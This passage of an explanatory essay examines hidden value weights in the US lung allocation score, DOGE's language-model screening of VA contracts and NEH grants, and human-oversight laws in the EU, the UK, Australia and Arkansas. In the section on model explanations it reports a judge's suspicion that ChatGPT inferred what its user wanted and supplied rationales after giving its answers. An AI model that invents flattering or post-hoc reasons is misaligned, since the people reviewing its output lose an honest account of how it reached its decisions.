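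Another worry is that the participants may not represent everyone affected. Someone too breathless to leave her bed is less likely to take part than a surgeon who hears about the exercise at work, and people who will need lungs in ten years don't yet know that it concerns them. Recruiting more widely would help, but averaging can hide disagreement however participants are recruited. If half of them would give urgency 40 points and survival 10, and the other half would do the reverse, the average is 25 each, which may be a fair compromise but is a weight nobody chose. The committee needs to know whether its 25 points came from agreement or from two equal groups that disagreed.

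### The blood-type correction

The designers of the new lung score included points for blood type because people with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, while lungs from those donors can go to people with any blood type. After the launch, monitoring showed that people with type O were getting transplants less often than before, so in September 2023 the network changed the blood-type points to help them more.

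A simplified example shows how the disadvantage arises. A long waiting list is half type O and half type A, the patients' scores are otherwise alike, and ten pairs of lungs of each type become available. All the type A lungs go to type A patients. If blood type earns no points, the type O lungs are split about evenly, so type A patients get 15 transplants and type O patients get five. To equalize the totals, type O patients must get enough points to receive nearly all the type O lungs.

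How far extra points move a patient up the ranking depends on everyone else's scores. Two extra points will move a patient past many others if most totals lie within three points of each other, but past very few if the totals are spread over 30 points. A committee therefore can't tell from the "5" in the table how much blood type will matter. Urgency has a maximum of 25 points and placement only 10, but placement will decide more of the offers if nearly all candidates score between 0 and 2 for urgency while their placement scores run from 0 to 10.

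### What publication achieved

The network corrected the blood-type problem about six months after the launch. In Britain, work on a replacement began more than ten years after the patient group warned about the five-year cap. The published weights probably helped the network act faster, because officials could adjust one set of points without rebuilding the models, and anyone could see afterwards what they had changed.

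In Britain, nobody had a duty to answer the patient group's objection, and later the computer system couldn't take in agreed changes quickly. Secrecy doesn't explain the delay. The patient group knew about the five-year limit in 2015 and described its effect accurately, and the service publishes monitoring reports and the minutes of its advisory group. The American problem was also easier to agree on. Hardly anyone thinks that type O patients deserve fewer lungs, but people disagree about how much a recipient's age should count.

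An open process can also be slow. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the one behind the American kidney formula took a decade, during which a far worse system remained in use.

The published points for lungs don't show every value in the formula either. The 25 points for survival after transplant cover only the first five years, the same limit that caused the trouble in Britain. If two adults are equally likely to be alive after five years, but one of them would probably live another 20, she gets no extra points for it. Anyone who thinks she should has to question how the formula defines survival, and people could easily debate whether urgency deserves 25 points or 30 without discussing that definition.

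## Language models that sort government grants and contracts

In 2025, US officials sorted contracts and grants with language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write replies to written instructions. Unlike the American lung formula, which gives each goal a published number, these models had no list of value weights. The weights came from the wording of an instruction and from whatever the model had learned about words such as "essential". Reporters obtained the instruction for contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and a lawsuit revealed the one for humanities grants.

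Both projects involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created in 2025. That February he gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans. It told the news organisation ProPublica, which revealed the project in June 2025, that it was reviewing all 76,000 of its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, started work for DOGE on 17 March and wrote the first version of his tool the next day. The tool labelled contracts that the VA could do without "MUNCHABLE".

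At ten minutes a contract, about 75 people could have read all 76,000 contracts in 21 working days, and the VA has nearly 500,000 staff. Lavingia, however, said nobody could do the job by hand in the time allowed. Ten minutes may be too little to judge a contract, but the model was given only the first 10,000 characters of each, or roughly 2,500 words, because Lavingia had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

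The tool went through each contract twice. On the first pass it extracted details such as the contract number and total value. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases had the correct figures. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors. On the second pass the tool decided whether the contract was munchable.

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* includes the opening lines of the instruction, which told the model to spare health-care IT "directly supporting patient care". Later lines listed things to cancel, including diversity programmes, "soft services" and work that VA employees could easily do. ProPublica reviewed the instruction with experts for a companion article, and they found that it left important terms undefined. For example, it didn't explain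 what made a consultant "necessary" or how to tell whether a price was reasonable.

Much of the value weight came from the word "directly" in the instruction, which protected only direct care and so gave very little weight to everything that makes that care possible. The tool marked several contracts for internet service as munchable. Its explanation in one case was that the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is a fair description, but a hospital can't work without an internet connection.

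The instruction also left open how the model should classify a contract when it had no information about it. For one contract, it recorded every field as "not found", yet marked the contract munchable for lack of evidence of clinical support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. Suppose 90% of the VA's contracts are needed. Cancelling one you know nothing about then makes sense only if keeping an unneeded contract is more than nine times as bad as losing a needed one. Few people would accept that ratio for cancelling contracts. It would be much easier to accept if "munchable" meant only that somebody should take a closer look, since a needless look takes an hour or two of staff time. The right threshold for marking a contract munchable therefore depended on what the VA did with the list.

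DOGE's revisions seem to have moved the threshold only toward cancellation. Lavingia thought one section of the instruction probably came from a session where a colleague had complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors concerned contracts the tool had failed to flag. Each clarification made cancellation more likely, and nobody had to say how many useful contracts they would risk to catch one more useless one.

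### What happened to the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put these at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees. He said that no contract ended "without human review" and that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. According to the VA, its contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times. Many people inside the department told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

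It isn't known how long the reviewers had. One employee recalled having just a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters, but both accounts predate Lavingia's tool.

By June 2025 the VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. Two dozen is about 1% of the contracts the tool had flagged. The reviewers may have rejected nearly all of the tool's suggestions, or the VA may have cancelled many more flagged contracts that reporters couldn't identify because it had not released the details, even to Congress.

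The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and declined to say whether it would keep using the tool. ProPublica reported that two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Scott Amey, general counsel at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's "stonewalling" left no confidence that anyone had properly checked whether the contracts were wasteful.

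### A question put to ChatGPT 1,162 times

The record is much fuller for the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, books and archives. Scholars' associations and writers sued after more than 1,400 of its grants were cancelled in April 2025. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

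Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities first rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium or low for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", or "N/A" if they saw no connection. They did this because presidential orders had told agencies to stop funding these subjects. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, received the ratings on 13 March 2025. Neither had previously worked in government or judged a humanities project.

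Fox then put the 1,162 grants rated "N/A" through ChatGPT, according to the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). For each one, he pasted in the short description from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the applications or the experts' assessments of them.

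The words "at all" set the threshold about as low as possible. A study of city building codes that spends one chapter on poor neighbourhoods relates only slightly to inclusion, but a yes-or-no answer can't show how slight the connection is. NEH staff had kept such distinctions by rating grants low, medium or high, but Fox marked every grant with any of those ratings as DEI.

A list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) dates the email containing the combined spreadsheet to 17 March. The whole classification had taken at most four days.

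| Stage | Number of grants |
|---|---|
| Rated "N/A" by staff and put through ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Marked as DEI by ChatGPT or by staff ratings | 1,057 |
| Not marked as DEI by either, but reviewed anyway | About 400 |
| On the lists "to cancel" | About 1,477 |
| Spared | About 40 |

The court papers don't give ChatGPT's share of the 1,057, but the other figures allow an estimate. If the 400 or so unmarked grants were the ones for which ChatGPT answered no, it answered yes for about 760 of the 1,162, or roughly two-thirds. Staff ratings would account for the other 300 or so.

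Most grants that received a "no" from ChatGPT still lost their funding. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox presumed these grants to be wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities. Even if all 40 spared grants came from this group, nine in ten grants in it were terminated. ChatGPT's classification supplied a reason for many terminations, but most of those grants would probably have been terminated without it.

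### The chairman's day to object

The termination letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. On 31 March, Fox emailed him that there was "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that this was a tactic to hurry McDonald. Fox also told McDonald and his colleague Adam Wolfson to pick the grants on the "N/A" list that seemed compatible with the administration's priorities, and said DOGE would cancel the rest.

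McDonald replied the next day. He wrote that the projects his staff had rated "N/A" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and that DOGE should let a grant continue wherever the spreadsheet's rationale showed no DEI component. He added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice and sent most of the letters on 2 April. They let McDonald and Wolfson propose exceptions only for grants that had no connection with DEI and either concerned the American Revolution or were ones whose cancellation "would not reflect well" on the administration.

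The spreadsheet McDonald reviewed had a "DEI Rationale" for each grant, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of them. He therefore did not know what instruction the model had been given or what text it had seen. When lawyers later showed him some of the rationales, he said that several made no sense.

McMahon ruled for the scholars and writers on 7 May 2026. She found that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. The government had argued that any classification of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require it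 to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

If Fox had given ChatGPT a precise definition of DEI, its answers would probably have been more consistent, but the terminations would still have been legally flawed because the government was cancelling grants for their viewpoint. The administration's lawyers maintain that a government may fund work that fits its own perspective. They argued this in a separate case about grants to University of California researchers, but the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal, which left in place a ruling that such terminations were probably unconstitutional (Mint, *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants*).

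### Why the model's reasons don't reveal its weights

Both tools gave a reason for each recommendation, so a reviewer might hope to find the value weights there.

| What the money was for | Reason the model gave |
|---|---|
| Maintaining ceiling lifts in VA hospitals | No evidence of essential medical procedures or direct clinical support |
| Checking VA medical records and billing | "Essential", but an administrative "soft service" |
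| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
| Digitising old anatomy books with paper flaps | "Promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" |

Reasons like these can help a reviewer find mistakes. The one for the plastics project has no apparent connection to diversity, and anyone who read it could have taken the grant off the list. But a reason names a consideration without showing how much it counted. The explanation for the records contract gives one consideration for keeping it and one against, and concludes that it should be cancelled. It doesn't show how essential the work would have had to be for the contract to survive. The same explanation could come from a model that slightly penalises administrative work or from one that would cancel any administrative contract.

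The stated reason may also have played no part in the answer. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, each based on the text before it, and Fox had told ChatGPT to give the yes or no first. Unless ChatGPT had already worked through the question in text that Fox didn't see, the explanation came too late to affect the answer. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests what Fox wanted and had supplied rationales to satisfy him. That is possible, but the words "at all" in the instruction could have produced many of the same answers without any such inference.

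Nearly every explanation at the VA included some form of the phrase "direct patient care", which came from the instruction, so a reviewer who read them would mostly have learned what Lavingia had asked for. People also give reasons that fit a decision they have already made, as the Colorado caseworkers seem to have done with risk scores. But a reviewer can at least ask a caseworker about a different family the next day, and she will usually remember what she said about the first one.

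Some of the unstated values in the humanities case were Fox's own. He testified that he regarded any grant about a particular minority's ethnicity, culture, gender or religion as DEI, and on that basis he defended ChatGPT's "yes" for a project on violence against women in the Holocaust. Before he used ChatGPT, he had searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", but not for "white" or "heterosexual". If he had added a sentence to the instruction giving his definition of DEI, NEH officials could have objected to it before the letters went out.

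### Working out weights from choices

A more promising approach is to give a model many choices and calculate the weights that would explain its answers, much as auditors recovered welfare weights from a ranking of Mexican households. With a language model, the auditor can make up her own choices and ask about as many as she likes.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes. Their method gives each outcome an average value, μ, and some random variation, σ. The chance that the model picks A over B is then

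Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. If A and B have the same average value, the model picks each half the time. If A is ahead by one standard deviation of the difference, the model picks it 84% of the time. A computer finds the values of μ and σ that best fit all the answers.

To get an exchange rate between two kinds of contract, the auditor varies the number of each. Suppose she asks a model which VA contracts to keep and finds from its answers that keeping *n* contracts of one kind has a value of ln(*n*) + *b*, where *b* is 2.0 for ceiling lifts and 0.2 for office cleaning (both numbers are invented). One lift contract then has the same value as about six cleaning contracts, because ln(6) is about 1.8, the difference between the two values of *b*. Lavingia's instruction left out weights like this 6:1 ratio.

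When Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to human lives, they estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It is hard to imagine anyone choosing that ratio. If the ratio is real, it arose from training, just as the hospital software's weight on Black patients' illnesses arose from predicting cost.

Researchers disagree about whether language models really have the preferences inferred from their answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that these preferences are unstable, because changing the format of a question can change the answers a great deal. Someone who really valued a Japanese life ten times as highly as another would presumably do so regardless of the format.

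Forced choices are especially open to this objection. A model that treats two outcomes as equal still has to pick one, so an irrelevant detail can decide its answer. The auditor can cancel out a tendency to pick the first option by asking each question in both orders. Swapping the order won't cancel out a tendency to pick the country with the shorter name, which will appear in her results as an exchange rate. Letting the model answer that the two outcomes are equal would reveal some of these cases. It could also hide a real preference if the model has learned to call all lives equal when asked directly but still favours some people when it sorts applications.

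The instability of exchange rates is evidence that they are not fixed properties of a model. But it should not reassure anyone whose grant is at stake, because an agency usually runs one instruction in one format and acts on the answers. Suppose ChatGPT had answered yes for 60% of the 1,162 grants in one format and 40% in another. At least 230 grants would then have depended on the choice of layout, which Fox may never have considered. An auditor should therefore measure the weights with the agency's own instruction, on the kind of text the agency uses. Exchange rates between lives in Japan and America are weak evidence of how a model will sort contracts, and newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies.

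### What a reviewer could check

Reading the prompt is the quickest check. A reviewer at the VA could have seen in a few minutes that it didn't define "necessary" and that the model got only the opening pages. She could have learned more by comparing the prompt with the results, as ProPublica's reporters did. One of them, Brandon Roberts, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the prompt had "tons of ambiguities" and that the results showed where it had gone wrong.

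Agencies might not voluntarily disclose the instruction they give a model. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. Lavingia, by contrast, published a version of his code in late March 2025, and VA contractors soon wrote to him, some to ask how to protect their contracts. Publication also lets contractors exploit the rule by putting "direct patient care" on page one. The VA could limit this by having the model read the whole contract.

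The reviewer can also reword cases and run them again. For example, ChatGPT marked a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California as DEI. She could change only the community, perhaps to Norwegian-Americans in Minnesota, and see whether the answer changes. If it changes across many such pairs, the group is affecting the result, whatever reasons the model gives. The scholars and writers pointed out that ChatGPT never marked a grant as DEI because it concerned white, male or heterosexual people. This suggests that the group matters, but descriptions may seldom mention those characteristics, and matched pairs would remove the doubt. She should also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the sentences, to find out how much the answers vary anyway.

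To check the threshold, people need to judge a sample without seeing the model's answers. If they reject 30 of 100 randomly chosen flags, the true share of bad flags is probably between about 21% and 39%. The sample should also include cases the model did not flag. At the VA, someone evidently noticed when the tool missed contracts that DOGE wanted to cancel, and the instruction was revised only to catch more of them.

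The NEH already had something close to a blind check on ChatGPT's answers, because its staff had rated all 1,162 grants "N/A" before Fox asked ChatGPT about them. ChatGPT answered "yes" for 760, each time contradicting a person who knew the agency's work. They disagreed partly because the staff had looked for grants that *promoted* DEI, while ChatGPT had to find any relation to it. A reviewer who wanted to know which grants promoted DEI would have taken 760 contradictions as a sign that something was wrong with the instruction. Fox, who was using ChatGPT to find more grants to terminate, treated them as results.

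These checks would still leave much hidden. By rewording cases, the reviewer can find that a word changes the answer, but not what the model learned that makes the word matter, or which untested words matter as much. Her results apply only to the model version she tested. She also can't test the software to measure the weights used by the people who act on its list. For that, she would need a record of which of the 2,000 flagged contracts the VA's staff decided to keep, and why.

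## Laws that require a human reviewer

A reviewer at the VA would have needed the prompt, the full text of each contract and enough time to read both. European law increasingly requires organisations to give reviewers this kind of help. It restricts decisions that software makes alone, and from late 2027 it will require many organisations to appoint a person who understands the software and can overrule it. A reviewer could have all of this and still not know how much worse her employer considers one mistake than another.

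| Law or ruling | Main requirement | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No significant decisions by software alone, with exceptions | Has applied since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A competent person who can understand and override a high-risk system | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards for decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
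| Australia's disability-insurance amendments | A published procedure before a computer makes an evaluative judgment | Passed in August 2026 and in force |
| *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* | Public notice before an agency adopts an algorithm as a rule | Decided in 2017; the agency has since replaced the algorithm |

### Scores that count as decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

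Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. A bank officer is a gate if the bank can't refuse a loan until she signs the refusal, and a switch if the refusal goes out automatically unless she objects within an hour. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, but an officer who signs every refusal without reading it still counts as one.

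In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to defend an automated score by saying that someone else made the final decision. A bank had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the result, because SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

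This test depends more on how people use a score than on what they are allowed to do with it. Nobody could observe how people used the Austrian employment service's system, because it never went live. In Poland, caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles, so a court would have had much better evidence that they drew strongly on the software.

Under the ruling, the applicant may still not reach whoever chose the value weight. Suppose a bank earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €4,500 on a default. By the threshold formula, it should refuse anyone with more than a 10% chance of default. A second bank also earns €500 but loses only €2,000 on a default, so its threshold is 20%. If the credit agency gives a man a 15% chance of default, the first bank refuses him and the second lends to him. Someone at the agency can check the 15% estimate but didn't choose either bank's threshold.

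In February 2025 the court ruled on how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable account of which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might help, but a complex formula would not be enough. If a firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

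Such an explanation might tell a woman that she would have got the contract if her income had been €200 higher. She could then check whether the firm had her income right. She would also know the phone company's cutoff, but not how many reliable customers it was willing to turn away to avoid one who wouldn't pay. To estimate that, she would need to know how often people just below the cutoff fail to pay.

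### Five abilities in the AI Act

Article 22 doesn't specify what the human should be able to do. The EU's 2024 AI Act is more specific about high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit and public benefits. Its Article 14(4) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to supply them in a form that gives the overseer five abilities. The table applies these abilities to the benefits office described at the start, which reviews claims with more than a 20% chance of error.

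| The overseer must be able to | For example, she could | What she learns about the value weights |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it | Notice that it rarely finds underpayments | Perhaps that its designers targeted overpayments |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Read the claim before looking at the score | Nothing |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 30% means about three in ten such claims are wrong | Nothing about why reviews start at 20% |
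| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Leave a flagged claim alone | Nothing, though she can apply a weight of her own |
| Interrupt the system | Stop it when a data fault flags a whole town | Nothing |

The first ability comes closest to covering the value weights. For instance, an overseer who understands the limits of the Allegheny score knows that it predicts removal from home, not harm. But a provider can fully describe a system's target and error rates without stating how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The provider may not even know this, because the office that uses the system often sets the threshold.

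The second ability is hard to guarantee, because people who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can easily check that an office has appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would catch a mistake.

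The power to override creates a different problem, because Article 14 lets the overseer disregard the output "in any particular situation" without requiring a particular kind of reason. A reviewer could therefore apply a private threshold of 50% instead of the office's 20%.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This could have helped the Polish caseworkers who feared trouble with their supervisors. But a caseworker who is allowed to change one client's profile still can't decide how many clients should be in each group. The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that people can do what oversight rules expect of them, but even a perfect overseer couldn't make that decision.

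*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes "normative judgments about justice and fairness" among an overseer's tasks. It recommends dividing oversight into at least three layers: people who check single outputs, people who look for patterns across many outputs, and people who enforce laws and contracts. It also warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. A caseworker is in roughly that position if her employer expects her to ensure fairness but hasn't told her what it means by fairness.

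Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the Act contains no measure of fairness and doesn't require anyone to disclose how they built fairness into a system. The first complaint is right, but the second needs qualifying, because an annex to the Act requires providers to record what a system is "designed to optimise for" and the reasons for their main design choices. A conscientious provider could state there how it weighs false positives against false negatives, but a less careful one could write "accuracy" without noticing that it has chosen to weigh them equally. Either way, the provider keeps the record for regulators, and the Act doesn't require anyone to show it to the person who checks the claims.

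These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and benefits. For AI that is part of products covered by separate safety laws, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

### Overseers with values of their own

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, has tested whether professional overseers prevent discrimination. In an experiment published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair.

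The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. When they used the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their own biases.

Both results can occur together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one system recommends men for 60% of jobs and another for 50%. Overseers follow either system in 80% of cases, and in the rest they choose a man 55% of the time. Men then get 59% of the jobs under the first system and 51% under the second. The designers' choice makes a difference of eight percentage points, while the overseers change each result by only one point, making the first slightly fairer and the second slightly less fair.

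In later interviews, the participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A manager who does this may understand the system and notice that it favours men, yet accept its recommendation of a man because she thinks he will cost the company less. Having all five abilities in Article 14 would not change her decision. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override. The Vienna researchers had similarly suggested that policy-makers tell reviewers which values a system should serve.

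The experiment is limited because no real jobs or loans were at stake, and a bank officer may be more careful when a customer can complain. It also tested discrimination, which the law already prohibits in hiring. Overseers would have even less guidance on questions the law doesn't answer, such as how many needless benefit reviews are acceptable.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

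The word "meaningful" makes it harder for an organisation to rely on a reviewer who approves every decision. In other ways the Act is more permissive than the EU's rule. An organisation may now let software make most significant decisions alone, as long as the organisation tells people about them, lets them respond and gives them access to a human who can intervene. The limits are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

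The Department for Work and Pensions says its staff decide every case that the model selects in the Universal Credit trial. If an agent studies the evidence and interviews the claimant before changing a payment, the human involvement is plainly meaningful. But the cost ratio has its effect earlier, when the model selects some claims for review and leaves out others. It is debatable whether this selection is a significant decision, since many reviews change nothing. A court could therefore be satisfied with the human involvement in every payment decision without asking how the department chose the threshold.

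### Judgments written down in advance in Australia

Australia has taken almost the opposite approach in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. While senators were trying to restore aged-care assessors' override power, Parliament passed the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), which lets a computer make some of the scheme's judgments. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the Act as in force.

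The law covers evaluative determinations, which Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Before a computer can do any of these, the head of the agency that runs the scheme must publish a procedure that links particular circumstances to fixed outcomes. For example, the answer is always yes if circumstances A to D are present and always no if E to H are. A human decides every other case. The computer must be able to identify each circumstance objectively, and the agency head must be satisfied that the procedure reflects how she would decide.

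The memorandum's example is a claim for a cheap piece of equipment. The computer could approve it if the price is below a set limit, the item is on an approved list and the purchase fits the person's existing plan. These conditions are objective, but the price limit depends on a value weight. Suppose 5% of such claims are unjustified, and an officer would identify them all if every claim were reviewed, at $60 each. Automatic approval is then cheaper for items below $1,200, because the expected loss, 5% of the price, is less than $60. If the agency also counts the claimant's trouble in waiting as a $40 cost, the limit rises to $2,000. The procedure would have to state the limit but not the reasoning behind it.

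This resembles what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits on a system before it runs and revise them when they see the results. A disability group that thinks $1,200 is too low can point to the number, which it couldn't do with an unexplained score. However, the agency head sets that number. She publishes the procedure the computer follows as a notifiable instrument, an official document that Parliament can't veto, although it can veto a minister's decision to extend automation to further parts of the law.

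Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, argued that the power was too broad. They cited a government count of 46 provisions in Australian law that let computers make decisions, but knew of none that expressly let computers exercise discretion. They suggested that a computer can safely check whether someone's name is on a list of citizens, because that is a matter of fact. University of Technology Sydney (2026) explained that deciding how much support a person needs, however, involves weighing several considerations and may have no single right answer. Brennan and colleagues would generally let computers exercise discretion only when the result clearly benefits the person. People with Disability Australia (2026), in *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, asked Parliament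 to prohibit automated decisions altogether.

The government says a computer will never make a subjective choice, because a person will already have turned the judgment into rules. This describes the equipment example fairly. It is less convincing for a decision about how many hours of care someone needs, where whoever writes the rules would make the subjective choice instead of the officer. That may be an improvement if the rules are public and well considered, and similar people would at least be treated alike.

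The law requires the agency to tell people when a computer made a decision about them, and they keep any existing right to an independent review of the decision's merits. A July 2026 amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they begin, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*. The Senate made further changes in August, but the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none that concern automation.

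The agency head can also replace a computer's decision with her own if she finds it isn't the correct or preferable one. Brennan and colleagues wanted ordinary officers to have this power too, because the agency handles about 660,000 payment claims a day and one person can look at very few of them. The government is also planning a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, iTnews reported.

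### Who approved the hours in Arkansas

The Arkansas case began with a change much like the one in Australian aged care. The state pays for carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgment to decide how many hours of care to provide. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm that used the assessments to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Many people lost hours although their health had not improved. Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued.

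Arkansas law requires an agency to give at least 30 days' public notice of a new rule and to let people comment on it. The recipients argued that the algorithm was a rule and that the department had not given proper notice of it, so they did not have to prove that the algorithm had misjudged anyone. The department had announced changes to the wider care programme, but its notice did not mention the algorithm. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court agreed that the recipients were likely to win on this point and upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm to cut their hours of care. A lower court struck down the rule the following year, and the department later adopted a different method.

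This approach covers value weights because it applies to the table of hours as well as to individual results. Suppose a draft rule gives 35 hours a week to people who can't eat without help and 20 to people who can eat but can't get out of bed alone. With a fixed budget, more hours for one group mean fewer for the other. Families, nurses and taxpayers can say whether those numbers are right before anyone loses care, without having to find a mistake in the software. The Polish constitutional court's objection, by contrast, did not address the shares of people in each profile.

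Public notice is a modest requirement, however, because the department could have announced the algorithm, read the complaints and still adopted the same hours. A notice can also be too technical to understand, and someone who needs help to get out of bed may never see it. British officials adopted the liver formula with its five-year limit even though a patient group had raised the limit with them three years earlier.

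It is also unclear how far the Arkansas reasoning extends. Most people would see a fixed table of hours as a rule, but a model that ranks benefit claims, with a threshold that changes with staff absences, looks more like ordinary office management, even though it can affect just as many people. An agency using such a model could argue that it has no rule to announce, and a court might agree.

Notice also does little for someone whose own assessment is wrong. If a nurse records that a man can eat without help when he can't, he gets 20 hours under a lawful rule. A nurse with the powers in Article 14 could correct this the same day. But she could also override the table for every patient she thinks deserves more than 20 hours, and the department would not have to explain why it chose 20.

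## Who should hold the authority to check

A nurse in Arkansas could correct a mistake in a man's assessment, but only the department could change the hours of care tied to it. Most of the earlier cases divide the work similarly, often by accident. The table compares the eight checkers, labelled by where they work.

| Checker | What the checker sees | Can detect a wrong fact? | Can detect a value weight? | May change that weight? | Answers to |
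|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker in an employment office | One client and a category | Yes, given time | Rarely | No | A supervisor |
| Call screener in child welfare | One report, the family's records and a score | Often | Sometimes suspects one | No | A supervisor |
| Judge | One defendant, a score and often a recommendation | Sometimes | Partly, as with youth | At sentencing, case by case; at bail, by helping to write the matrix | Appeal courts and, in some places, voters |
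| Assessor in Australian aged care | One applicant, the answers and a funding level | Yes | Rarely | No | An employer under contract to the department |
| Statistical auditor | Thousands of decisions and their results | In groups, seldom in one file | Yes, with data on who benefits | No | Whoever commissioned the audit, if anyone |
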